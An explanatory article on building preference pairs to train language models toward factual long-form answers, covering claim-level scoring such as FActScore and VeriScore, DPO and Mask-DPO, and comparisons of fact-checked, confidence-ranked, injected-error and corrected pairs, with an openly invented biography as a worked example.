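# Sampled-and-verified versus injected-error preference pairs for training factual long-form answers

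## What is a preference pair for factuality, and how is a long answer scored?

When large language models answer open questions at length, they make some false statements, called hallucinations. One way to reduce hallucinations is to train the model on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and one marked as worse (the rejected answer). Training makes the model more likely to produce the chosen answer and less likely to produce the rejected one.

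Developers already use preference pairs to make chatbots more helpful, but helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the plain, correct answer "Canberra". In a preference pair for factuality, the chosen answer is the more accurate of the two.

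Researchers agree less on where the two answers should come from. The model can write both, and researchers can then rank them using either a fact-checker or the model's own confidence. Or an editor, usually another language model, can add errors to a good answer or correct a bad one. Either way, researchers need to measure how accurate a long answer is, if only to test the model afterwards.

### Why long answers are hard to grade

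A biography usually contains both correct and incorrect statements, so it is harder to grade than a one-word answer. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted about 4.4 pieces of information in the average sentence that ChatGPT wrote about a person, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In their illustration, one biography gets two thirds of its facts right and another gets a tenth right, but a strict pass-or-fail grader gives both a zero. That grader could not be used to make a preference pair from the two biographies, because a preference pair requires ranking one answer above the other.

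A grader also has to check the whole answer, because Min and colleagues found that errors grow more frequent towards the end. Errors were also much more frequent for obscure people, with the share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies falling from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. A single biography held between 26 and 41 facts on average, depending on the model, and human checking cost about $4 per biography. At that price, checking the 3,550 biographies that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues generated for one of the datasets in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) would have cost about $14,000, so researchers use language models to do the checking.

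### From text to score

FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues built, works at the level of the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. Most later work says "claim" for much the same thing. A language model first splits the answer into claims. For each claim, a retrieval program then looks for evidence in Wikipedia. Fonseca Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, who rebuilt the tool with open models, describe this step: the program searches with the topic and the claim together and keeps the five most relevant passages. A second language model receives those passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The last step is arithmetic. If an answer contains *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

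$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{S}{T}$$

and the error rate is one minus that. A model's FActScore is its average precision over all the prompts that it answered. Refusals drop out of the average.

Min and colleagues deliberately chose the word "supported", which is weaker than "true". A correct claim that Wikipedia omits counts as unsupported. Their definition also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim weighs the same, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, which is why so much factuality research is about biographies.

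FActScore's assumptions hold less well for other kinds of writing. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out that an explanation of plant pigments may include a line such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which no source could confirm or refute. FActScore still extracts it as a claim, and the answer loses marks for a harmless comparison. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to identify it in the real world, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It also reads each sentence along with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns such as "she" or "it" with the name of the subject.

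VeriScore also uses different evidence. It enters each claim as a Google Search query and collects up to ten results, with their titles and short text snippets. A language model then decides whether the results support the claim. The possible verdicts are supported, contradicted and inconclusive, but Song and colleagues merge the last two into "unsupported" because outright contradiction was rare. When human annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted; the rest were inconclusive. An "unsupported" claim is therefore usually one that the search failed to confirm, rather than one shown to be false. VeriScore's main score is F1@K, which combines precision with a recall term that reaches its maximum once an answer contains *K* supported claims.

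### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Elin Tarvas, an invented botanist, and the model returns this text, answer A:

> Elin Tarvas was an Estonian botanist. She was born in Tartu in 1902, studied at the University of Helsinki and earned a doctorate in 1931. She described three species of moss and wrote the handbook *Mosses of the Baltic Coast*. She won the Holm Medal and died in Stockholm.

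An equally invented encyclopedia article serves as evidence.

| Claim | What the article contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tarvas was Estonian | Estonian | Supported |
| 2. Tarvas was a botanist | Botanist | Supported |
| 3. Tarvas was born in Tartu | Tartu | Supported |
| 4. Tarvas was born in 1902 | 1902 | Supported |
| 5. Tarvas studied at the University of Helsinki | University of Tartu | Unsupported |
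| 6. Tarvas took a doctorate in 1931 | 1931 | Supported |
| 7. Tarvas described three species of moss | Three species | Supported |
| 8. Tarvas wrote *Mosses of the Baltic Coast* | The same title | Supported |
| 9. Tarvas won the Holm Medal | No mention | Unsupported |
| 10. Tarvas died in Stockholm | Uppsala | Unsupported |

Seven of the ten claims have support, so factual precision is 0.7 and the error rate is 0.3. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) defines detail level as the number of correct facts in the answer, which is 7 here. Both numbers are worth reporting because the single sentence "Elin Tarvas was a botanist" has a precision of 1.0 but a detail level of 1. Detail level also differs from length, since the three unsupported claims make answer A longer without making it more detailed.

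Two small changes to the example show how the measures differ. If the answer also included the sentence "Her life is a lesson in patience", FActScore might well extract an eleventh claim, find no support for it and lower the precision to 7/11, or 0.64. VeriScore would ignore the sentence. If a museum's website listed Tarvas among the winners of the Holm Medal, a Google search could find that page and raise the score to 8/10, but a checker limited to the encyclopedia would still mark the claim as unsupported.

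### What the training does with a pair

Most work on factuality pairs trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO removes the separate reward model used in the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That approach first fits the reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly while staying close to the original model.

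The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of comparisons. In it, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues then use a known result: for any reward function *r*, the language model that best balances reward against drift is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

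where ∝ means "is proportional to": for each prompt, a constant factor makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

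The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen answer and *y_r* the rejected one.
- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*.
- π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate given answers.
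- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the chosen answer then becomes twice as probable as it was and the rejected answer half as probable, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Each update also gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

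The formula gets information about accuracy only from the labels "chosen" and "rejected", and each label applies to a whole answer. If one of the ten claims in a chosen biography is false, the loss still treats it as part of the better answer, like the other nine.

### Whose text is in the pair

Text is on-policy if it is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from any other source, such as a person, another model or an editor's rewrite. Papers differ on how to classify answers the model generated before training began. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if the current model or a recent checkpoint of it wrote them, including a batch generated before training. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, call such a batch off-policy, because the model keeps changing while the stored answers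 stay the same. By their stricter definition, only online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers that are scored as it learns, is on-policy. The looser definition is more useful for comparing sources of pairs, since it separates a model's own mistakes from those that come from another source.

Even in the looser sense, an answer is on-policy only for a particular model. Tian and colleagues sampled their training answers from Llama-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, so the answers are on-policy for that model but off-policy for its successor, Llama-2, which they also trained.

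### Four pairs from one biography

To build pairs about Elin Tarvas, two more texts are necessary. Answer B is a second sample from the same model:

> Elin Tarvas was an Estonian botanist, born in Tartu in 1902. She took a doctorate in 1931, described three species of moss and wrote *Mosses of the Baltic Coast*. She directed the Tartu botanical garden, taught evening classes and married a geologist.

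The article supports everything in it except the geologist, which makes nine claims out of ten. Answer C is a clean text with nine claims, all supported:

> Elin Tarvas was an Estonian botanist. She was born in Tartu in 1902, studied at the University of Tartu and took a doctorate in 1931. She described three species of moss and wrote the handbook *Mosses of the Baltic Coast*. She died in Uppsala.

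| Kind of pair | Chosen | Rejected | What settles the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Answer B (9 of 10 supported) | Answer A (7 of 10 supported) | Checking claims against outside evidence |
| Confidence | Answer A (average confidence 0.76) | Answer B (average confidence 0.65) | The model's own estimate of its claims |
| Injected-error | Answer C | Answer C, but born in "Riga" and with a doctorate in "1938" | An editor inserted the errors |
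| Corrected | Answer C, as a repair of answer A | Answer A | An editor fixed or removed the errors |

A verified pair consists of two answers sampled from the model being trained (on-policy) and ranked by a fact-checker. The better answer can still contain errors. In the example, the geologist error is in the chosen answer, so it goes into training as part of the preferred text.

A confidence pair also uses two samples, but no outside evidence. In Tian and colleagues' version, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In which city did Elin Tarvas die?", and a model answers it 20 times. If the largest group of matching answers has 12 members, the claim scores 0.6. The long answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. Tian and colleagues rely on evidence that large models tend to be more consistent where they are right. Where that holds, ranking by confidence should mostly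 agree with ranking by outside evidence. The invented numbers in the table show a case where the two rankings disagree, because the model keeps repeating "Helsinki" and "Stockholm" but its answers vary about the botanical garden, which is real.

An injected-error pair starts from a good answer, often written by a person or a stronger model, and the rejected answer is a version of it with errors deliberately added. Chaduvula and colleagues instruct a language model to insert two or three factual errors while keeping the text fluent and confident. *KnowTuning* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the answer into claims, uses a model to falsify them, and joins the results to form the rejected answer. The chosen answer is a rephrased version of the original. No fact-checker has to rank the two answers, because it is already known which one had errors added.

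A corrected pair is made by fixing errors in an answer instead of adding them. In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) use the simplest form, rejecting the model's original answer and choosing the corrected one. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) mix corrected pairs with verified ones. They correct a false claim if the subject seems to be within the model's knowledge and delete the claim otherwise. They then pool the original and revised answers, score them all, and draw pairs from the pool.

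The injected-error pair and the corrected pair in the table have the same chosen answer, word for word, and differ only in what the model learns to avoid. With the corrected pair, it learns to avoid Helsinki, Stockholm and a doubtful medal, all of which it wrote unprompted. With the injected-error pair, it learns to avoid Riga and 1938, which an editor made up and the model might never have written.

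## How do pairs ranked by fact-checking a model's own samples work?

Most later work on verified pairs builds on FactTune-FS, a recipe that Tian and colleagues published in 2023. It is named after FActScore, the fact-checker it uses to rank the model's answers. A companion method, FactTune-MC, ranks them by the model's own confidence. FactTune-FS needs no human labels, and it needs the fact-checker only during training, so the finished model answers without looking anything up.

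### FactTune-FS, step by step

For biographies, the recipe runs as follows:

1. Tian and colleagues chose 355 well-known people with Wikipedia pages, 296 for training and 59 for testing.
2. Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies of each person. It sampled at temperature 1.0, a setting that follows the model's own word probabilities, so the ten versions differ.
3. FActScore gave every biography a score, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims and a small Llama model checking them.
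4. Ten biographies make 45 possible pairs. The researchers kept all of them except ties, which gives at most 13,320 pairs for the 296 training people.
5. They ran SFT on all the sampled biographies, good and bad, and then DPO on the pairs.

Every pair was kept, so a biography of middling accuracy is the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others. Medical questions went through the same steps, with 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing, six questions per condition, and six answers per question.

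The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, with factual precision in brackets.

| Model | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.78 / 12.16 (0.568) | 10.75 / 6.31 (0.630) |
| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.81 / 3.75 (0.812) | 10.88 / 4.50 (0.707) |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 12.19 / 5.19 (0.701) | 11.75 / 6.75 (0.635) |
| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 17.06 / 2.00 (0.895) | 12.53 / 3.47 (0.783) |
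| Llama-2-Chat as released | 19.03 / 6.41 (0.748) | 9.63 / 5.50 (0.636) |
| Llama-2-Chat, FactTune-FS | 19.94 / 4.06 (0.831) | 9.38 / 5.25 (0.682) |

In all four comparisons with SFT, the tuned model made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones. Inference-time intervention and DoLa, which adjust the model while it writes instead of retraining it, never produced both improvements at once.

Tian and colleagues report that FactTune-FS has a 58% lower error rate on biographies than Llama-2-Chat (0.105 versus 0.252), the version of Llama-2 that Meta had already trained on human preferences. Compared with the SFT model, the error rate is 65% lower. Neither figure measures what factuality pairs would add to a finished chatbot. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat itself on such pairs, its error rate on biographies fell by a third, and its medical answers averaged 5.25 incorrect claims,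 down from 5.50.

FActScore both ranked the training answers and graded the results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to count facts and errors in the Llama-1 answers, using the Wikipedia article as a reference. By these counts, accuracy rose from 0.582 to 0.846 on biographies and from 0.662 to 0.838 on medical questions. FActScore gave 0.669 and 0.921 for the biographies, overestimating both models' accuracy but showing about the same gain. On the medical questions, it showed a gain of 27 points, compared with 18 by the human counts.

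GPT-4 also judged the tuned Llama-1 less conversational than the SFT model in 31 of 40 cases. The models' biographies of the businessman Mukesh Ambani differ in both accuracy and style. The SFT model gave his birthplace as Mumbai, while the tuned model correctly gave Aden, in Yemen, but only after stating his net worth.

FactTune-FS is now mostly of historical interest, because its 7-billion-parameter models are several generations old and its biography test covered 59 famous people. But its procedure has lasted, and later researchers examined its parts to see which ones matter.

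### Why more accurate answers trained a worse model

In a pilot study with Llama-2-7B, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the model look things up when writing the chosen answer, so that the answer would be more accurate than anything it could write unaided. Training on these answers made the model less factual.

Given five sample biographies, the model wrote ten more for each of 495 people. It then wrote another ten for each person with ten Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. Both collections were used for SFT and for DPO, and the resulting models were tested on 183 people, some famous and some obscure. FActScores here are percentages.

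| Training | Imitated or chosen text | Rejected text | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| None, with Wikipedia passages | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT | Own samples | – | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT | Written with passages | – | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | Own samples, higher score | Own samples, lower score | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
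| DPO | Written with passages | Own samples | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Biographies written with Wikipedia passages were much more accurate than those written without them, scoring 55.4 against 39.1. Yet the model trained to imitate them did slightly worse than the model trained to imitate its own unaided samples, and DPO widened the gap to 18 points. The verified pairs, which followed the FactTune-FS method, helped by only a few points.

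Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to unfamiliar facts. If the model has not already learned where an obscure botanist studied, one training example that names the university will hardly teach it. The model may instead learn that a good biography names a university, and then name one for the next botanist whether or not it has learned the correct one. The counts in the last row are consistent with this explanation. The model made about 48 claims per biography, roughly 10 more than after SFT on the same kind of text, and got fewer of them right.

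A later SFT experiment supports the explanation. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training on Wikipedia text with training on a model's own samples after a checker had removed unsupported claims, so both sets contained only supported claims. The researchers also matched the number of claims per training answer and used the same outside model to rewrite both sets as running text. Across three models and three subjects (biographies, plots and medical terms), training on the model's own text gave higher precision in all nine comparisons. For Mistral-7B on biographies, precision was 69.5% with the model's own text and 54.9% with Wikipedia text. For Llama-2 on plots, training on Wikipedia text lowered precision from 47.4% to 25.8%, while training on the model's own text raised it to 59.1%. Because the two sets were roughly equal in accuracy, length and style, familiarity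 is the most likely cause of the difference, at least for SFT.

### From biographies to a general assistant

The rest of Lin and colleagues' paper applies this lesson to Llama-2-70B as a general assistant. This is harder because some requests, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, don't need fact-checking. Their method, FLAME, therefore starts by having the model sort instructions by whether the answer needs knowledge from Wikipedia.

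FLAME treats fact-based instructions differently in both stages of training. In SFT, instructions that need no facts keep their human-written answers. For the 1,013 fact-based instructions out of 3,200, FLAME replaces the human answers with samples from the pretrained model, so that they contain nothing new to it. In the DPO stage, the model writes four answers to each new instruction. Each answer is scored on the share of its claims that are correct and rated from 1 to 5 on how well it follows the instruction. For fact-based instructions, the most and least accurate answers form a verified pair, unless their instruction-following ratings differ by more than half a point. Without that condition, some pairs would teach the model to be accurate but unhelpful. The final mix had 4,211 verified pairs and 18,603 pairs ranked for helpfulness.

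Compared with the same training minus the factuality steps, FLAME raised FActScore on biographies from 42.3 to 47.9 and on other fact-seeking instructions from 41.6 to 48.7. In a head-to-head test of helpfulness it won 51.2% of the time, so the accuracy seemed to cost nothing. (In a later retest, Amatya and colleagues reproduced the biography gain but not the preserved helpfulness, and found no significant gain over the untrained model on a common benchmark.)

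The verified pairs account for only part of FLAME's gains. With the new SFT stage and helpfulness pairs alone, the biography score reached 46.3, and the verified pairs added 1.6 of the 5.6 points gained overall. On the other fact-seeking instructions, they added 4.8 of the 7.1 points. No version matched the pretrained model with five sample biographies in its prompt, which scored 53.1, so FLAME limited the loss on biographies that ordinary assistant training causes but did not eliminate it.

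Lin and colleagues also compared using every pair, as FactTune-FS does, with using only the best answer against the worst. Using all pairs with a clear difference in score increased the number of pairs from 3,315 to 5,126, but raised the biography score only from 44.9 to 45.0.

### True sentences in the rejected answer

The labels in verified pairs are rough. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their checker found, and this ranking correlated with human annotations at 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. In some pairs, then, the answer marked as better is probably the less factual one.

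Even when the label is correct, DPO rewards errors in the chosen answer, such as the geologist in the invented biography of Elin Tarvas, and penalises true statements in the rejected one. For example, it makes Answer A's true opening, "Elin Tarvas was an Estonian botanist", less likely. Where both answers make the same claim, the two effects may partly cancel, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

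Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, deal with this by leaving the misleading sentences out of the loss. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the ones before it. The logarithm that DPO uses is therefore a sum, with one term per sentence:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_i \ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

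Here *s_i* is the *i*-th sentence and *s_{<i}* stands for all the sentences before it. Mask-DPO keeps only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct in }y_c}\ell_i\;-\;\beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect in }y_r}\ell_j\right)$$

The masked sentences still serve as context for the ones that follow, but the loss neither rewards nor penalises them.

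In the Tarvas example, the mask removes the sentence about the geologist from answer B, and the opening sentence and the one about her mosses from answer A. A sentence that mixes true and false claims still counts as incorrect. Answer A's second sentence correctly gives her birthplace as Tartu, her year of birth and her doctorate, but it also makes the false claim about Helsinki, so training penalizes the three true claims along with the false one. In answer B, the mask removes a true claim about the botanical garden because it is in the same sentence as the claim about the geologist. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that sentences are too coarse a unit and expect better results from an annotator that can mark single phrases.

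Gu and colleagues took 8,046 training questions, such as "What is a hei-tiki?" (a Māori pendant), and sampled 32 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a hallucination checker called ANAH-v2 to label every sentence, then paired the answer that had the highest share of correct sentences with the one that had the lowest. They tested the trained model on 177 questions about other topics. ANAH-v2 graded the test answers, but because it had also selected the training pairs, they graded the answers with FActScore as well. Both scores are percentages.

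| Training | ANAH-v2 score | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.19 | 19.43 |
| FactTune-FS recipe | 56.83 | 22.67 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.44 | 23.43 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 |
| Mask-DPO, pairs sampled from another model | 59.43 | 21.33 |
| Mask-DPO, chosen answers written with a reference document | 39.43 | 16.16 |

The small model overtook Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the ANAH-v2 score, where the larger model got 53.44. The first four rows of the table are in the same order under FActScore, but Mask-DPO's gain is 6 points instead of 28, and the mask accounts for 2 of those 6. The FActScore results are safer to rely on because FActScore was not used to choose Mask-DPO's pairs. On biographies, which were not in the training data, Mask-DPO raised FActScore from 30.29 to 39.39, only slightly above the 37.97 reached by the FactTune-FS recipe without the mask. Correct claims per biography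 also fell from 16.83 to 12.16 with Mask-DPO, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers.

The last two rows of the table show that pairs sampled from another model, InternLM2-7B, helped much less than the model's own samples, and that chosen answers written with a reference document left the model worse than no training at all. Lin and colleagues also found this second result in the pilot study. In both cases, training on such answers made the model long-winded. Here, the number of sentences in its test answers rose from 937 to 2,224. Gu and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that the two answers in each pair came from different prompts. The model could then learn from DPO to imitate whatever marks an answer as written from a document, such as its length, and ignore accuracy. Their experiment cannot separate this from the effect of unfamiliar facts, and both may contribute.

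### How far the training carries over

Preference pairs can't cover every subject, so the method's value depends on how well it works on questions unlike the training data. Gu and colleagues studied this by cutting their training set in two ways, and found that the variety of topics mattered more than the number of questions per topic. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.03, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.04. With two thirds of the data, the set with more topics scored 73.03 and the other scored 71.56.

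They suggest that training on some topics helps with others because a model stores topics in a kind of network and hallucinates when it mixes up neighbours. Correcting one topic would then make the model more accurate on neighbouring topics too. To test this, they split the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them, measuring distance with Llama-3.1's own internal representations. Training on the near half gave 73.43 and on the far half 68.94. When they measured distance with another model's representations, or split the topics at random, the difference was under one point. This is good evidence that closeness matters and that which topics are close depends on the model.

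Their other test is less convincing. They let each model answer every question up to 256 times and kept the answer that ANAH-v2 scored highest. The trained model led the untrained one by 23 points with a single attempt and by 13 with 256. Gu and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that training changed the model's knowledge as well as which answers it tends to give. But the lead nearly halved, and what remains could also come from a change in style that raises ANAH-v2's scores. Training also affected unrelated skills. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.72 to 47.68, while scores on two other reasoning tests rose.

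Training on only biographies generalises less well to other tasks. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) built about 2,750 verified pairs of biographies of popular figures for each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the models on biographies and on three other tasks: open-ended questions with long answers, short knowledge questions, and questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The first two columns give FActScore and the last two give accuracy, all in per cent.

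| Model and training | Biographies | Open-ended questions | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, before | 82.11 | 60.37 | 22.99 | 68.09 |
| Llama-2, DPO on biographies | 87.35 | 62.37 | 36.18 | 65.11 |
| Llama-2, with single-fact pairs added | 88.08 | 63.66 | 39.03 | 69.56 |
| Llama-3, before | 86.37 | 69.14 | 82.91 | 74.29 |
| Llama-3, DPO on biographies | 91.94 | 72.32 | 56.01 | 70.21 |
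| Llama-3, with single-fact pairs added | 90.69 | 69.49 | 67.30 | 77.27 |

Training on biography pairs improved biographies and, by two or three points, other long answers. Both Llama-2 and Llama-3 got worse at short questions. On questions with false premises, Llama-2 improved by 13 points from a very low starting score, while Llama-3 dropped by 27. One possible reason for Llama-3's drop is that biography prompts never contain false premises, so the pairs don't train a model to contradict the user, but that would not explain Llama-2's improvement.

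Yuan and colleagues blame what they call under-alignment, meaning that the training barely changes the model's behaviour outside biographies. They had the untuned Llama-2 predict the tuned model's answers word by word, and counted the words that the tuned model ranked higher than the untuned one did. These words were about three times as common in biographies as in answers to open-ended questions. Under-alignment fits the small gains on open-ended questions, but it cannot explain Llama-3's 27-point drop on false premises, because a model whose behaviour had barely changed would not lose that much.

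Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to add pairs about single facts. They split the biographies into claims and ask the model several times whether each claim is true. If its verdicts disagree, the fact is only partly learned, and a right and a wrong verdict become the chosen and rejected answers. Adding 2,063 such pairs raised the average over the four tasks for both models under all five training algorithms they tried, including DPO. For long answers, the benefit is doubtful. With Llama-3, the new pairs lowered precision on open-ended questions under all five algorithms, and under DPO they erased nearly all of the earlier gain. Most of Llama-3's improvement came from false premises and short questions, the tasks most like true-or-false questions. Even with the new pairs, Llama-3 with DPO averaged 76.19, below the 78.18 it scored before any factuality training.

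As the number of biography pairs grew, Llama-2's precision on biographies and open-ended questions soon stopped rising, and its accuracy on short questions fell sharply. Gu and colleagues saw steady improvement from more data, but their extra data added new topics or kinds of question. Their broad training set also raised precision on biographies by nine points, while biography pairs raised precision on other long answers by only two or three. The comparison is loose because the models and scorers differ, but it favours fact-checking answers on many subjects over fact-checking many versions of the same task.

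## Can a model's own confidence replace the fact-checker?

Fact-checking needs reference texts, and some subjects, such as technical support for a company's own software, have few good ones. Ranking answers by the model's own confidence needs none. On biographies, this method has produced most of the precision gain that fact-checked pairs produce. It has done less well on medical questions, and it rewards errors that the model makes confidently.

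### Scoring one claim

Tian and colleagues tested this idea with FactTune-MC, which differs from FactTune-FS only in how it scores an answer. Suppose one of the sampled biographies claims that Elin Tarvas died in Stockholm. The researchers ask the model 20 times which city she died in. If it answers "Stockholm" 12 times, "Uppsala" 5 times and "Tartu" 3 times, the claim scores 12/20, or 0.6. The question has to be specific, because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split its answers between "cello" and "basketball". That would lower the score for "cello" even if the model has learned that he plays it.

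The score depends on neither the correct answer, Uppsala, nor the city the biography named. A biography that said "Uppsala" would lead to the same question and, apart from chance variation, the same 0.6. The score therefore measures how confident the model is when it answers a question, and training favours biographies that stick to questions it answers confidently.

### Confidence pairs beside fact-checked pairs

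The table compares the two ways of ranking. The last two columns give correct and incorrect claims per answer, with precision in brackets.

| Model and task | Precision before | Ranked by fact-checking | Ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 0.568 | 14.81 / 3.75 (0.812) | 10.59 / 2.94 (0.783) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 0.701 | 17.06 / 2.00 (0.895) | 11.31 / 2.06 (0.846) |
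| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 0.748 | 19.94 / 4.06 (0.831) | 20.91 / 4.84 (0.812) |
| Llama-1, medical | 0.630 | 10.88 / 4.50 (0.707) | 12.31 / 6.88 (0.642) |
| Llama-2, medical | 0.635 | 12.53 / 3.47 (0.783) | 11.41 / 4.80 (0.704) |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 0.636 | 9.38 / 5.25 (0.682) | 10.34 / 5.69 (0.645) |

On biographies, confidence pairs gave about three quarters or more of the precision gain from fact-checked pairs. On medical questions they gave less than half, and Llama-1's errors rose from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer. One possible reason is that many medical questions have several correct answers, which would lower a model's measured confidence even when its answers are correct.

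For Llama-2's biographies, the two rankings led to almost the same number of errors but different amounts of detail, with 11.31 correct claims against 17.06. The confidence scores in all these runs came from Llama-1, so Llama-2 was learning from an older model's confidence.

Tian and colleagues also varied the scoring procedure, using 12 answers per claim. Their best version for biographies reached a precision of 0.840. A version that needed less computation skipped the questions and had the model regenerate each name or other entity in place, which gave 0.693. Matching answers with GPT-3.5 instead of by comparing words lowered precision to 0.794. Tian and colleagues suspect that the word comparison always errs in the same direction, which would do little harm to a ranking, while GPT-3.5 errs in both.

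They also tried entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across all the groups. A 12–8 split and a 12–5–3 split both score 0.6 by the largest group's share, but the second has higher entropy. Entropy did worse on biographies (0.810) and better on medical questions (0.711 against 0.673), so neither measure is clearly better.

### Training the model to judge its own claims

A model may recognise a wrong answer even when it cannot reliably produce the right one. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is "A. True" or "B. False". The probability the model gives to "A" is the claim's score. Unlike in FactTune-MC, two answers to the same question, such as "Stockholm" and "Uppsala", can get different scores.

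Untrained Llama models were overconfident in this role, so Zhang and colleagues trained the judge first, and called the result Self-Eval-SKT. They took about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and had the model answer each one several times. A separate program compared every answer with a reference answer. The judge then learned to prefer "A" for correct answers and "B" for wrong ones, using the loss

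$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(r_+\mid q,a)-\log\pi(r_-\mid q,a)\big)$$

where *q* is the question, *a* the sampled answer, *r₊* the right verdict and *r₋* the wrong one. Repeated answers stay in the data. If the model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of ten, the judge gets eight examples of rejecting it, so this training directly targets confident errors.

Zhang and colleagues' description of their method as needing no external knowledge holds for the biographies used for DPO, but not for the judge, which was trained on external reference answers.

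The judge's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Training raised the AUROC on all five multiple-choice tests, for example from 0.53 to 0.60 on medical exam questions and from 0.80 to 0.85 on common-sense questions.

The next table shows FActScores on biographies, in per cent, with correct and incorrect claims in brackets.

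| Source of the ranking | Llama-1 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.72 (7.70 / 16.92) | 40.54 (8.84 / 12.65) |
| FactTune-MC | 30.92 (10.98 / 21.33) | 42.71 (12.64 / 16.16) |
| Untrained judge | 31.33 (6.21 / 13.19) | 42.73 (8.46 / 11.17) |
| Self-Eval-SKT | 38.28 (8.54 / 13.49) | 46.50 (12.12 / 14.44) |

Training the judge accounts for most of the gain. For Llama-2, however, precision rose because the model added more correct claims than incorrect ones. Errors per biography also rose, from 12.65 to 14.44.

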